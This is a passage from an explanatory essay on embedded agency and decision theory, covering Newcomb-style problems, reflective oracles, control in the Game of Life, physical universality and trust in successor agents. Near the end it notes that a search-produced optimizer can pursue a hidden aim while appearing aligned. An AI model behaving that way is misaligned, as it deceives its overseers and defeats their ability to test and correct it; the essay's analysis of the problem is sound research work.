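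Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the action that would be the best news about its payoff. If the predictor is right with probability q whichever choice the agent makes, the expected payoffs are:

- one box: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − q) + 1,000

Taking one box is better when 2q − 1 > 0.001, so the predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* works through the example of a 99% accurate predictor, for which the expected payoffs are $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two. At 51% accuracy, they are $510,000 and $491,000.

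The prisoner's dilemma between exact copies has a similar structure. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a deterministic automaton, two copies in identical surroundings must make the same move, so either both get 3 points or both get 1.

Now let independent noise flip each copy's choice with probability e. If both intend to cooperate, each expects

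3(1 − e)² + 5e(1 − e) + e² = 3 − e − e².

If both intend to defect, each expects

(1 − e)² + 5e(1 − e) + 3e² = 1 + 3e − e².

Intending to cooperate is better by 2(1 − 2e) points. This advantage falls steadily from 2 points without noise to 1.6 when e is 10% and zero when e is 50%, where the intention makes no difference. A little randomness therefore weakens the case for cooperating but doesn't remove it.

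Under causal decision theory (CDT), both calculations are mistaken, because an agent should choose by what its action would cause, and nothing it does today can change what the predictor did yesterday. If the opaque box contains the million with probability p, taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000p, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 however accurate the predictor is. If the twin will cooperate with probability c, intending to defect is better by (1 − 2e)(1 + c). Noise shrinks both this advantage and the evidential case for cooperating by the factor 1 − 2e, so the choice matters less but the disagreement remains.

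Evidential theorists reply that people who take one box tend to leave rich. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* gives the response of James Joyce, a causal theorist, that this compares people with different opportunities. Someone who takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty never had a chance at the million. This is a fair point about a single choice, but a designer who must settle an agent's program before the predictor examines it has a different problem, because the program affects what goes into the box. Even by causal reasoning, the designer should build an agent that takes one box.

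Meulemans and colleagues favour EDT for embedded agents, because such an agent's choice is evidence about what similar agents will choose. Agents might be similar because they came from the same source or because they found the same solution to a task. A world containing similar agents has a shorter description than one in which every agent is different, so a learner that prefers short descriptions will expect some similarity from the start.

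### Betting on the Past

Arif Ahmed's case Betting on the Past needs no predictor. *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of Ahmed's argument, describes an agent, Suzie, who must either raise or lower her hand. With each action she accepts a different bet on the proposition P that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand.

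| Suzie's action | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Raises her hand | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Lowers her hand | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Suzie is certain that the world is deterministic. If she lowers her hand, P must be true and she wins $1. If she raises it, P must be false and she loses $1. But she cannot affect the distant past, and raising her hand pays $9 more whether P is true or false. CDT therefore recommends raising it, a bet she is certain to lose. An agent in the Game of Life could face the same bet about its world's starting grid.

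Some causal theorists accept this result. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws* (EDC, ch.5), leans towards raising the hand, because a past state that settles Suzie's action resembles a prediction in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz also argues that the wording makes lowering look better than it is. If P is the proposition that the past causes her to lower her hand, she can make P false by raising it, so she should lower it according to CDT too. If the bookmaker settles the bet by watching her hand, the payoff depends on her action and not on the past. The case is hard only when P describes only the ancient state of the world.

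Others want a version of CDT under which Suzie wins her dollar. Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, give no weight to any outcome that the agent knows would break the laws of nature. This removes the $10 win and the $10 loss from Suzie's table, so lowering her hand is better. The rule doesn't change CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem in ordinary cases, because the agent doesn't know which outcomes the laws forbid.

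A third group, including Joyce, denies that Suzie faces a real decision, since each state of the world she considers already settles what she does. Sandgren and Williamson object that people in such situations can still need different advice. One person might be almost sure that an action will cost $100, while another person is almost sure that it will earn $200, and it seems wrong to tell both that they have nothing to decide. This objection is persuasive for anyone designing an agent for a deterministic automaton, because the past determines every choice the agent makes there.

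One can also say that the past would have been different if Suzie had acted differently, much as 't Hooft does for measurement settings in superdeterminism. On this view, she should lower her hand. But an agent who reasons this way about every past event may also have to take one box in Newcomb's problem, which CDT's defenders want to avoid.

Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, showed how hard it is to avoid this kind of trade-off. Elga considered every theory that values an action by its average payoff on the supposition that the agent takes it, which includes EDT and the main versions of CDT. Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent thinks is probably true. Let H say that the state of the world in 1900, combined with D, entails that the agent now raises its hand. A causal theorist would like to give two pieces of advice:

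- If raising the hand endorses D and lowering it denies D, an agent that cares only about being right should raise it.
- If the agent badly wants H to be true and slightly prefers to lower its hand, it should lower it, because it cannot affect H. This is the reasoning behind taking both boxes.

For the second piece of advice to hold however strongly the agent wants H, H must be at least as likely on the supposition that the hand goes down as on the supposition that it goes up. Writing the supposition as a subscript, we get

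P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not D).

The first step holds because D and a raised hand together imply H. The last step holds because H and a lowered hand together imply that D is false. So the agent is at least as likely to be right if it lowers its hand and denies D as if it raises its hand and endorses D, which contradicts the first piece of advice.

Several replies drop the assumption that one kind of supposition fits every problem. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* lets the question under discussion determine what stays fixed when the agent imagines acting differently. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2024) treats the laws of nature as predictors and uses the fact that an agent's beliefs can change as it settles on a choice.

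Kment's answer gives physics the largest role. It says that an agent should follow EDT if facts beyond its influence determine its action, and CDT if they do not. If the agent is unsure, it should take a weighted average of the two evaluations. An agent that knows it lives in a deterministic automaton should therefore reason differently from one whose choices are not determined by the past. If Kment is right, lemonhope's reservation about nondeterminism matters a great deal for designing agents, even when the observable odds are the same.

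### A version with indeterministic laws

Ahmed's draft also replaces the deterministic laws with stochastic ones. Suppose a proposition Q about the distant past is 20% likely to be true if Suzie does A and 80% likely if she does B. The payoffs are:

| Suzie's action | Q is true | Q is false | Average, given the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | wins $3 | loses $1 | −$0.20 |
| B | wins $1 | loses $3 | +$0.20 |

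A is better by $2 in both columns, so CDT recommends A, even though people who choose A lose money on average. The case can therefore arise in an indeterministic world, since it only requires the past to be correlated with the choice. If Q were 50% likely whichever action was chosen, the past would not be evidence about the choice, and A would be better on both theories.

Chance makes CDT's advice easier to defend, because choosing A no longer guarantees a loss. The case now looks like Newcomb's problem with a fallible predictor, where many philosophers already accept the causal answer. But chance also creates a difficulty for Sandgren and Williamson's rule, because it is unclear whether an agent who is only 99% sure that an outcome would break the laws should ignore that outcome. If the rule requires complete certainty, its advice changes abruptly when a tiny doubt appears, but any lower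 threshold looks arbitrary. Sandgren and Williamson leave the choice open and set aside laws that are indeterministic throughout.

### Death in Damascus

In the examples so far, chance has only weakened the link between a choice and a prediction. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper described in 1978, chance gives the agent a new option. Death has predicted whether you will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will wait for you there. CDT gives no stable answer, because whichever city you expect to be in, the other looks safer.

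An agent that fails to revise its beliefs as it deliberates can also lose money. In an example from *Death in Damascus*, the agent thinks going to Aleppo has only a 0.01% chance of killing it, and buys a $1 ticket that pays $11 if it survives. But Death has foreseen the trip, so the agent has no chance of surviving and loses its dollar.

A coin that Death cannot predict raises the chance of survival to one half. Ahmed's "Dicing with Death" puts a small price, d, on using such a coin. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let x be your probability that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT, Damascus is worth 10x, Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x), and the coin is worth 5 − d. The two cities' values add up to 10, so at least one is 5 or more. CDT therefore never recommends paying for the coin, even though everyone who refuses it and picks a city meets Death.

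In *Dicing with death*, Schwarz replies that a causal agent would not simply pick a city. It would deliberate until it was evenly undecided, and then something in its machinery would break the tie. The result depends on whether Death can predict that tie-breaker, as well as the coin:

| What Death can predict | Causal agent's average | Evidential agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5 | 5 − d |
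| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only the tie-breaker | 0 if it stays undecided | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 if it stays undecided | 0 |

The causal agent does worse only in the third row. Even there, Schwarz argues, CDT does not recommend staying undecided, because an undecided agent knows it will die and every alternative looks better. But no alternative is stable either. Schwarz calls this "a little awkward" and suggests that decision theory may give no recommendation here, or may need an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. Such a rule could favour the coin.

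Lu questions whether the third row makes sense, since a world with truly random coins seems an odd place for a perfect predictor of people. One plausible physical explanation is that a digital processor is built to suppress random disturbances, so its choices can be highly predictable even in a world where radioactive decay is not. It is harder to dismiss Lu's further claim that the case for paying looks weaker once someone explains Death's powers.

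A designer can often avoid the third row by connecting the agent's tie-breaker to its own quantum random number generator. This moves the agent to the first row, where it has a 50% chance of survival and pays no fee. In a deterministic automaton where Death can read every relevant cell and compute fast enough, the agent cannot leave the last row. In this problem, the best result any design can achieve therefore depends on whether the world is deterministic or random.

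*Cheating Death in Damascus* instead proposes functional decision theory, in which an agent reasons about what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. A predictor that models the procedure would then have made a different forecast. But the procedure may be a fixed program with only one possible output, so the theory needs a way to reason about logically impossible alternatives, which the five-and-ten agent lacks.

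### Reflective oracles

When two agents predict each other, randomness can hide their choices and also make consistent beliefs possible. Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano showed how in *Reflective Oracles* (2015). A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, such as "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?" It must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random, with whatever odds are needed.

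The machine in the diagonal argument is designed to falsify every forecast about itself. It queries the oracle on whether its chance of emitting a glider is greater than ½, and emits one exactly when the answer is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the machine would never emit a glider, and if it always answered no, the machine would always emit one, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the machine emits a glider with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

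The same method works for two players in matching pennies, where one wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Each asks the oracle whether the other is more than 50% likely to play heads. The matcher plays heads after a yes and tails after a no, and the other player does the opposite. If the matcher were more than 50% likely to play heads, the other player would always play tails. The matcher would then get a no and always play tails too, which is a contradiction. Every other unequal pattern fails in a similar way. The only consistent result is that both play heads half the time, which is also the equilibrium in ordinary game theory.

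Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proved that consistent answers exist for all such questions at once, using a fixed-point theorem of the kind that John Nash used to prove that games have equilibria. Some of the answers must be random, because no fixed yes-or-no answer about the contrary machine is consistent. Meulemans and colleagues' Reflective Universal Inductor relies on this construction.

No program can answer every question that a reflective oracle answers. A program might still answer questions about a limited set of programs that all stop within a fixed time, but it would need longer than that to calculate the right probabilities. Otherwise, one of the programs in the set could calculate them itself and act to make them wrong. Agents that consult the oracle must also be unable to predict its random answers. A deterministic world could meet this condition only if agents can't read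 the cells that hold the digits used to produce those answers.

### What a predictor needs

Real predictors have no oracles, so they can create Newcomb's problem only if they have access to something that varies with the agent's choice, such as the agent's program, past behaviour or character. EDT favours one box only if the million is more likely after one-boxing than after two-boxing, by more than one chance in a thousand. A good overall record does not guarantee this. If nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor that always forecasts "both" is right 90% of the time, but the opaque box is always empty.

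The simplest way to predict a digital agent is to copy its program and memory, give the copy the inputs that the original will receive, and run it first. The predictor must know those inputs and have a head start or a faster machine. It may also have to hide its forecast from an agent that would do the opposite. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a predictor can also use an announced forecast to control an agent. If more than one forecast would come true once announced, the predictor can choose the one it prefers. An agent that foresees this can decide in advance how to respond to each forecast, to its own advantage.

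Quantum mechanics limits copying. Suppose a device could copy any unknown qubit. It would turn |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum evolution is linear, so the device would turn (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 into

(|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2,

which is an entangled pair, not two independent copies of the original. This is the no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published in 1982.

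The theorem does little to prevent the copying of an ordinary computer program, because the program's bits are like the states |0⟩ and |1⟩, which the device copies perfectly. Someone who knows how a quantum state was made can also make another. Imperfect copies are possible too. In 1996 Vladimír Bužek and Mark Hillery described a device that produces two copies of an unknown qubit, each of which passes a test for the original state with probability 5/6. The randomness of measurement is a bigger obstacle. If an agent and a perfect copy each measure a separate qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and act on the result, their actions match only half the time.

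Chaos limits prediction in a different way, because a predictor must know the agent's state more precisely for every extra step it looks ahead. But an agent's choice often doesn't depend on such fine detail. Suppose a predictor is perfect except when the choice depends on digits it cannot measure, in which case it guesses and is right half the time. If this happens in a fraction r of cases, its accuracy is 1 − r/2. The evidential case for taking one box disappears when accuracy falls to 50.05%, which would require r to reach 99.9%, so noise or chaos would have to control almost every choice.

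An agent facing Newcomb's predictor may prefer to be predictable. If it decides by a coin toss and the predictor can only guess, it receives $500,500 on average, compared with $990,000 for taking one box against a predictor that is 99% accurate. In the Damascus problem, the same coin would save its life half the time. The usefulness of chance also depends on the stakes. If the transparent box held $500,000, EDT would recommend taking one box only when the predictor's accuracy was above 75%, and unmeasurable digits would remove the advantage of one box if they determined just half the choices.

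## Reversibility and how much of the world an agent can control

lemonhope's two reservations, about chance and real numbers, leave out another difference between physics and the Game of Life. The known microscopic laws of physics are reversible, but Life's rule is not.

In Life, a lone live cell dies after one step and leaves no record that it was there. Much more information can disappear in the same way. Suppose a 30 by 30 square contains 100 marked cells, spaced three apart in each direction, and any combination of them starts out alive while every other cell is dead. Each live cell has no live neighbours, so it dies. No dead cell has more than one live neighbour, so none comes alive. All 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰, therefore lead to the same empty grid.

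In physics, as far as anyone knows, information spreads out but survives. The text of a burnt letter is still present, in principle, in the exact state of the smoke, ash and light. As Aaronson, in *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, points out, physical laws would even allow someone to unscramble an egg, given complete knowledge of its microscopic state and precise enough tools. Aaronson adds that most physicists no longer think black holes are an exception, because they evaporate and their radiation should carry away the information that fell in. (Measurement may be an exception, if quantum states really collapse at random.)

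Reversibility affects how much of the world an agent can change and what the change costs.

### Flint's control question

In 2021 Alex Flint, an independent AI researcher, posed a puzzle about control in Life. The grid is a square 10³⁰ cells on a side. A designer chooses the starting contents of a smaller square in one corner, 10²⁰ cells on a side, without seeing the rest of the grid, which starts out random. The control question is whether any starting pattern in the corner can make the whole grid resemble a smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps.

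The designer chooses only one cell in every 10²⁰. A glider can cross the grid in about 4 × 10³⁰ steps, so signals have plenty of time to travel. But the grid has 10⁶⁰ cells, and the time allowed is one step per cell. A single machine that took many steps to clear each cell would not finish, so the designer would need a huge number of machines working at once.

No pattern can succeed against every possible remainder. Suppose the rest of the grid is empty except for a copy of the designer's pattern, rotated by 180 degrees, in the opposite corner. The grid then looks the same after a half turn, and it keeps this symmetry forever because Life's rule treats all directions alike. It can therefore never become a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. The remainder could also contain a rival machine built to draw a frown. Flint therefore changed the question to require success with at least 99%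 of random remainders.

Rival machines are very unlikely to occur by chance. A particular pattern of n cells has a probability of 2⁻ⁿ of appearing at any given place, and there are about 10⁶⁰ places, so we should expect the random part to contain a given pattern only if the pattern has at most about 199 cells. That is roughly a 14 by 14 square, which is far too small for a computer built from Life's known parts.

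Flint also had to restrict the goal to a simple picture, which the final grid only has to come close to. For any one remainder, the designer has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible starting patterns, and each leads to exactly one final grid. There are 2^(10⁶⁰) possible grids, so the designer can reach only a tiny fraction of them, and some have no predecessor at all.

One way to draw the smiley face might be to build an AI in the corner, with sensors, a program and some means of growing. Flint's "AI hypothesis" is that any pattern that comes to control a region much larger than itself does so by perceiving, thinking and acting in a way we would recognise as AI. An exploding star affects a large region, but it does not count as controlling it because it cannot arrange matter into a chosen shape. If the hypothesis is true, we could define AI by its influence on the future without identifying its inputs and outputs.

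Several readers objected that a fixed machine would be enough. Random Life grids settle into debris that looks much the same everywhere, so a method that clears one part should clear the rest. Finding the method might take great intelligence, but the designer could then build it into the starting pattern, and the machine would not need any intelligence itself. The objection is strong against the hypothesis as a claim about Flint's puzzle, because the designer already knows the rule and the odds for every cell, which leaves the machine nothing general to learn.

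Flint replied that matter in our universe is also spread fairly evenly, yet rearranging it on a large scale seems to require intelligence. If Life is different, it would be interesting to know why. Other readers pointed out that trees and bacteria have transformed the Earth without thinking. Flint accepted that they belong in the same category as AI in this respect, but if "AI-like" includes bacteria, the hypothesis is a much weaker claim.

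### Clearing debris in Life

Any solution, intelligent or not, has to clear away the debris that the random part leaves behind. Hobbyists call these small still or oscillating patterns ash. In the forum thread *Life inside the game of life*, the user itaibn tested whether a stream of gliders could cut through ash. Streams with one glider every 200 or 1,000 steps cleared a narrow diagonal path, which in some runs was 10,000 cells long. Streams with one glider every 30 or 100 steps did not seem to work. At one glider every 200 steps, each extra cell of path took about 20 gliders, or 4,000 steps.

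Some debris, such as an eater, absorbs the gliders and blocks the path. Wider paths are also harder to clear. itaibn tried alternating between two neighbouring lanes, with 1,000 gliders in each, but further tests showed this did not work. Another experimenter fired gliders along 20 adjacent lanes and built up a stalagmite of debris instead of clearing a channel.

Even checking whether a place is empty is hard, because anything a machine fires at a piece of ash can make it explode into more ash. One contributor to the thread suggested a test reaction that sends back a glider if it takes place in empty space. If the glider didn't return on time, the machine would go back to clearing. The test could wrongly indicate empty space, because debris could also happen to send back a glider. If a successful cleaner did need tests like this, it would be crudely perceiving and reacting, which would somewhat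 support Flint's hypothesis.

Dave Greene, a Life hobbyist, later described experiments from October 2021 that made a workable cleaner look much more likely than it had a year earlier. Nobody had yet proved that one could exist, but Greene thought a very slow machine might draw the smiley face more than 99% of the time.

The Game of Life is irreversible, which may help a machine that clears away unwanted patterns, because they can disappear without leaving any information behind. In a reversible world, the machine can only move that information somewhere else.

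### Physical universality

In *Is there a physically universal cellular automaton or Hamiltonian?*, Janzing (2010) asked about a much stronger kind of control. A world is physically universal if, for any finite region of a grid and any transformation of its contents, someone can set up the cells outside the region so that, after some fixed number of steps, the region contains the transformed version of whatever it held at the start. For example, the outside cells might rotate the contents of a 5 by 5 square by 90 degrees. The same setup must work for all 2²⁵ possible contents.

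The ability to create any pattern is not enough. In a world where every cell copies its left-hand neighbour at each step, a designer can fill a region with any pattern by placing that pattern to the left and waiting. But the region's old contents just move to the right, and nothing in this world can compute anything from them.

Computational universality isn't enough either. A computer in Life works on data that someone has encoded as gliders, and it may be unable to read or change ordinary cells. Aaronson imagines a universe full of "eggheaded nerds" who can search for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture but cannot build a shelter from a hail of live cells.

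Two features rule out physical universality. The first is irreversibility. In Life, a lone live cell deep inside a region vanishes after one step, before any signal from outside can reach it, so no machinery can produce a result that depends on whether the cell was there. The second is impenetrable walls, which are possible in some reversible automata, such as the physicist Norman Margolus's model of colliding billiard balls, which can run any computation. If a region contains a closed box made of these walls, nothing outside can detect whether a particle is bouncing around inside. Nothing can remove the box either, so many final patterns are impossible.

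In *A Physically Universal Cellular Automaton*, Schaeffer (2014) constructed the first automaton known to be physically universal. Its cells have two states. Its rule swaps the contents of diagonally opposite cells in each 2 by 2 block, except that a block with exactly three live cells stays the same.

```
one live cell        three live cells
# .      . .         # #      # #
. .  ->  . #         # .  ->  # .
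```

After each step, the division into blocks shifts diagonally by one cell, so a live cell that has just crossed one block can cross the next. It therefore behaves like a particle moving in a straight diagonal line. Two particles pass through each other. When three meet in a block, two are moving towards each other, and the third turns back. The number of particles never changes.

Schaeffer proved that if all the particles start inside a square 2n cells wide, the square will be empty after 2n steps. The particles form four clouds that move away in the four diagonal directions and never meet again. Each cloud has n² places, each either full or empty, so the four clouds together carry 4n² bits, the same number as the square originally held. Collisions inside the square can affect which places are full but not where the places are, so a designer knows in advance where to catch the information.

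The machinery outside the square consists of more particles, which the designer positions to arrive at exactly the right times. The process has four stages:

1. The machinery catches the four clouds. Collisions turn or copy their bits until all the bits are travelling north-east in a single column.
2. Further collisions act as logic gates, which work backwards from the bits to find out what the square contained at the start.
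3. More gates apply the desired transformation, then calculate which four clouds would produce the new contents if they met in the square.
4. The machinery sends those four clouds into the square, where they arrive together.

Schaeffer estimates that a simple transformation of a 10 by 10 square would take about 50,000 steps. The result lasts only a moment because the particles keep moving and scatter again.

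This world is poorly suited to agents because any finite collection of particles scatters. A finite machine surrounded by empty space therefore cannot keep computing forever, and an agent like Emmy would soon fly apart. Aaronson notes that a second layer of machinery could rebuild the first, a third could rebuild the second, and so on, but each layer would have to be in place from the start.

Physical universality is possible in one dimension as well as two. *A One-Dimensional Physically Universal Cellular Automaton* (Salo and Törmä, 2015) gives an example in which particles move one or two cells per step in either direction. When two particles of the same speed meet in a cell, any particles there with the other speed reverse direction. *A Physically Universal Quantum Cellular Automaton* (Schaeffer, 2015) gives an example that satisfies a quantum version of the definition, which requires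 the machinery to carry out any reversible quantum operation on a region, to any desired accuracy.

Nobody knows whether our universe is physically universal, and Aaronson expects the answer to depend on how one adapts the definition to quantum theory and gravity. Schaeffer's construction also needs conditions that real engineers never have. The designer must control every relevant cell outside the square, and Aaronson describes the machinery as "wildly sensitive to the tiniest amount of noise". Some errors would be undetectable even with better machinery. If a cell in the square flips by accident before anything outside can read it, the new contents are still a legal state with a consistent past.

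### Moving the line between system and controller

Janzing's interest in physical universality came from a problem about experiments. Suppose a computer controls a laser, which changes the state of a few trapped ions. Physicists usually describe the ions in microscopic detail and treat the computer and laser as outside controls. But the computer and laser are also made of particles. If we include them in the system, we need another controller to explain how they were set up, and then a controller for that one.

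In a physically universal world, the same rule describes every level. Any region can be the system, and its surroundings can be the controller. Salo and Törmä emphasise that a machine that takes patterns apart is itself a pattern, so a larger machine can take it apart too.

This arrangement suits Emmy much better than Alexei, whose brain is never part of the game. It also means that Emmy cannot make any part of herself permanently safe. Janzing proved that in a physically universal world, no finite set-up can guarantee that a region will enter a chosen state and stay there forever, regardless of what the rest of the world contains. If such a set-up existed, then by physical universality some arrangement of the outside would swap the contents of the region and its protective machinery with those of a distant place. The region would then hold whatever the distant place had held, which could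 be anything, so the protection would have failed.

For robust delegation, this means that an agent cannot lock a goal inside a successor and rely on the laws of physics to protect it. It could do so in a world with impenetrable walls, but then nobody, including the agent, could correct the goal later.

Agents also have to operate their controls without knowing or setting the state of every particle. Janzing (2018), in *Simple negative result for physically universal controllers with macroscopic interface*, considered a controller specified only by the proportion of cells in each state within several large regions, within a small error. Suppose that every controller fitting this description flips one particular cell and leaves the cell to its right alone. If the entire controller is moved one cell to the right and the regions are large enough, the proportions hardly change, so it still fits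 the description. But the laws are the same everywhere, so the moved controller flips the right-hand cell instead, which contradicts the assumption. A description at this level therefore cannot guarantee an action on one exact cell.

The argument works for both classical and quantum automata. Yet people do manipulate single atoms, with instruments they set up by hand. Janzing suggests defining the target by its position relative to the controller rather than its absolute position. This is difficult because a large device has no position that is exact to within a single cell. If some of its parts moved by one cell and others did not, it would be unclear whether the device had moved. The result therefore shows a problem with one definition of universal control, not a limit on what laboratories can do. The problem matters less for an agent whose goals concern large-scale features of the world,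 because it rarely needs to act on one exact cell.

### Landauer's limit and the cost of control

Reversibility also makes it costly to erase information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. If nothing else changed, two different states of the world would become one, which a reversible law does not allow. The old value must therefore affect something else, usually the random motion of nearby molecules. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer concluded that erasing one bit releases at least

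E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At room temperature, 300 kelvin, this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Erasing a terabyte would have to release only about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, far less than any present-day computer uses for the job.

Charles Bennett later showed that a computer can avoid this energy loss by using only reversible steps, so Landauer's argument sets no minimum on the energy needed to compute. Janzing and Wocjan (2018), in *Does universal controllability of physical systems prohibit thermodynamic cycles?*, object that such arguments usually leave out the clock or other device that drives the computation, and they wanted a model that includes it. They measure the resources an operation needs by the number of cells that must start in a known state when all other cells may be random. By Landauer's principle, preparing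 each of those cells takes at least a fixed amount of energy.

On this measure, some worlds allow endless operation at a finite cost. Janzing and Wocjan add a third state to Life, a brick that never changes and counts as a dead neighbour. A ring of bricks around a blinker protects it from everything outside. The blinker then flips its cells forever, so the cost per flip falls towards zero. Margolus's billiard-ball automaton also allows endless operation inside protective walls, and it is reversible.

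Schaeffer's automaton does not allow this. Janzing and Wocjan proved that a device that restores a chosen block of four cells to its original state n times needs at least n/4 − 1 other blocks in a known state. A million restorations would therefore need at least 249,999 blocks. So many are needed because information always leaves in straight lines. Each moving position that might hold a particle crosses the target only briefly, so new particles must keep arriving, and the designer has to prepare all of them at the start.

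This automaton is an extreme case because everything in it scatters. Janzing and Wocjan leave open whether other physically universal worlds could do better, but they proved a weaker result for all such worlds. If the surroundings are random and every arrangement is possible, any finite pattern has some chance of eventually turning into any other pattern of the same size. Physical universality therefore lets an agent's surroundings change it, as well as letting the agent control them.

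### Why agents need a low-entropy start

An agent needs cells in a known state for its memory as well as its machinery. Suppose Emmy lives in a reversible world and wants to record a bit b in a memory cell that holds m. She can't overwrite m, because that would destroy information. A reversible operation can instead set the cell to 0 if m and b are equal and to 1 if they differ. If m was 0, the cell now holds a copy of b. If m was random, the new value is random too, and Emmy can learn nothing about b from it. Each new record therefore uses up a blank cell, and Emmy can only make more blank cells by moving the old information elsewhere.

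If the whole world started out random, Emmy would have no reliable supply of blank cells. A reversible rule only rearranges the possible states of the world. If all states are equally likely at the start, they stay equally likely, so order can appear only as a rare accident. Janzing suggests a more promising starting state, with half of the grid blank and the other half random. These halves represent the cold and hot parts of a universe, and interesting structures can grow where they meet.

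This gives Flint's puzzle a definite answer in any reversible world with two states per cell. Once the designer has chosen the corner, the rest of the grid can start in 2^(10⁶⁰ − 10⁴⁰) equally likely ways, and reversibility means that each leads to a different final grid. A final grid counts as a success if at least 90% of its cells match the target picture, and only about 2^(0.47 × 10⁶⁰) grids meet this standard. Even if the machine could reach all of them, its chance of success would be at most about 2^(−0.53 × 10⁶⁰), which is effectively zero. More intelligence would not help, because the corner is much too small to absorb the disorder in the rest of the grid.

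If hobbyists build a smiley-face machine in Life, its design will therefore not carry over to reversible physics with equally random surroundings. This counts against the strong reading of lemonhope's claim, which is that designs that work in an automaton also work in real physics. The design would fail even if the reversible world were deterministic and had only two states per cell, so neither continuous values nor chance explains the failure.

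Real agents can still control a great deal because their surroundings are far from random. The Earth receives concentrated energy from the hot Sun and radiates waste heat to the cold night sky, and agents can use this temperature difference to clear their memories and repair their machinery. In a reversible toy world, the designer has to supply something similar, such as a large blank area, or even a well-designed agent will eventually run out of places to put its disorder.

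## Successors and parts in a noisy world

Robust delegation is about whether a successor that an agent builds keeps doing its job, and subsystem alignment is about whether the agent's own parts do. Some of the difficulty is logical and would be the same under any laws of physics. The rest comes from accidental damage, which never happens in the Game of Life but happens constantly in real matter.

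### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the logical difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. A wants to build a successor, B, that follows the same policy and uses the same system. B looks like an easy successor to approve, but the proof fails:

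1. A must prove that whatever B does is safe.
2. A knows B's program, so A can prove that if B takes an action b, then T proves "b is safe".
3. To conclude that b really is safe, A also needs to prove "if T proves that b is safe, then b is safe". A needs this for every b that B might choose.
4. By Löb's theorem, if T proves that statement, then T also proves "b is safe".

T would therefore prove that every action is safe, including burning down the house that A wants to protect. If T proves only true statements about safety, it cannot supply step 3, and A cannot approve B.

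A could approve a successor that used a weaker system, if T could prove that system reliable. But that successor would need a still weaker system for its own successor. If A started with the strongest of 100 systems, each able to prove the next weaker one reliable, the line of successors would end at the weakest. A could also check each of B's actions in advance, but it would then have to do all of B's thinking itself. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, follow Yudkowsky and Herreshoff in requiring that a theory of trust work even when the agent cannot predict what its successor will do.

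The obstacle arises in any world that can contain a theorem prover. Löb's theorem requires T to contain enough arithmetic to describe its own proofs, whatever machine searches for them, so the same four steps apply to a computer made of gliders and one made of silicon. Neither computer can search through infinitely many proofs, but Andrew Critch later proved a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length.

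Randomness in the world does not remove the obstacle either, because the obstacle depends on how the agent reasons. Demski and colleagues, crediting Stuart Armstrong, explain that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent can reason with probabilities or insist on proof whether its world is a deterministic automaton or a random one.

Demski and colleagues sketch some positive results for agents that maximise expected utility. They say a property "tiles" if an agent with that property has no motive to change it. Their simplest theorem concerns an agent that chooses its whole policy in advance. For any policy that involves rewriting itself, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, so rewriting is never strictly better if payoffs depend only on outward behaviour.

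They call this result "not very satisfying", because the agent never has to reason about a later version of itself. A more realistic theorem needs stronger assumptions, including that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. The framework also assumes that self-modifications always work and that the hardware runs the software faithfully, which are assumptions about physics that do not hold when there is noise.

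### Parts with aims of their own

Subsystem alignment also has a central problem that does not depend on physics. Suppose Emmy wants a program to water her greenhouse. She tests a million candidates on 100 dry days and keeps the one with the best score. One candidate aims to keep the soil moist, and another aims to keep the pump running. They do the same thing on dry days and so get the same score, but in a wet month the second floods the greenhouse.

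A misaligned part could be harder to detect if it is more capable. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an optimizer produced by a search has an incentive to look aligned with the search's purpose, whatever its own aim is.

All of this requires only a space of programs rich enough to include optimizers and a test that cannot cover every situation. Any computationally universal world can supply both, so noise, continuous values and a particular grid are not needed.

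### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

Von Neumann's self-copying machine is an early and complete example of delegation in an automaton. Each cell can be in one of 29 states. One is blank, 16 are wires that carry pulses in four directions, four are junctions, and eight are for cells under construction. The machine has a movable arm that builds new cells and a long row of cells describing the machine's body.

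The machine uses this description twice. It first follows the description as instructions to build a second body. It then copies the description cell by cell, without interpreting it, and attaches the copy to the new body. Without this copy, the offspring could not reproduce.

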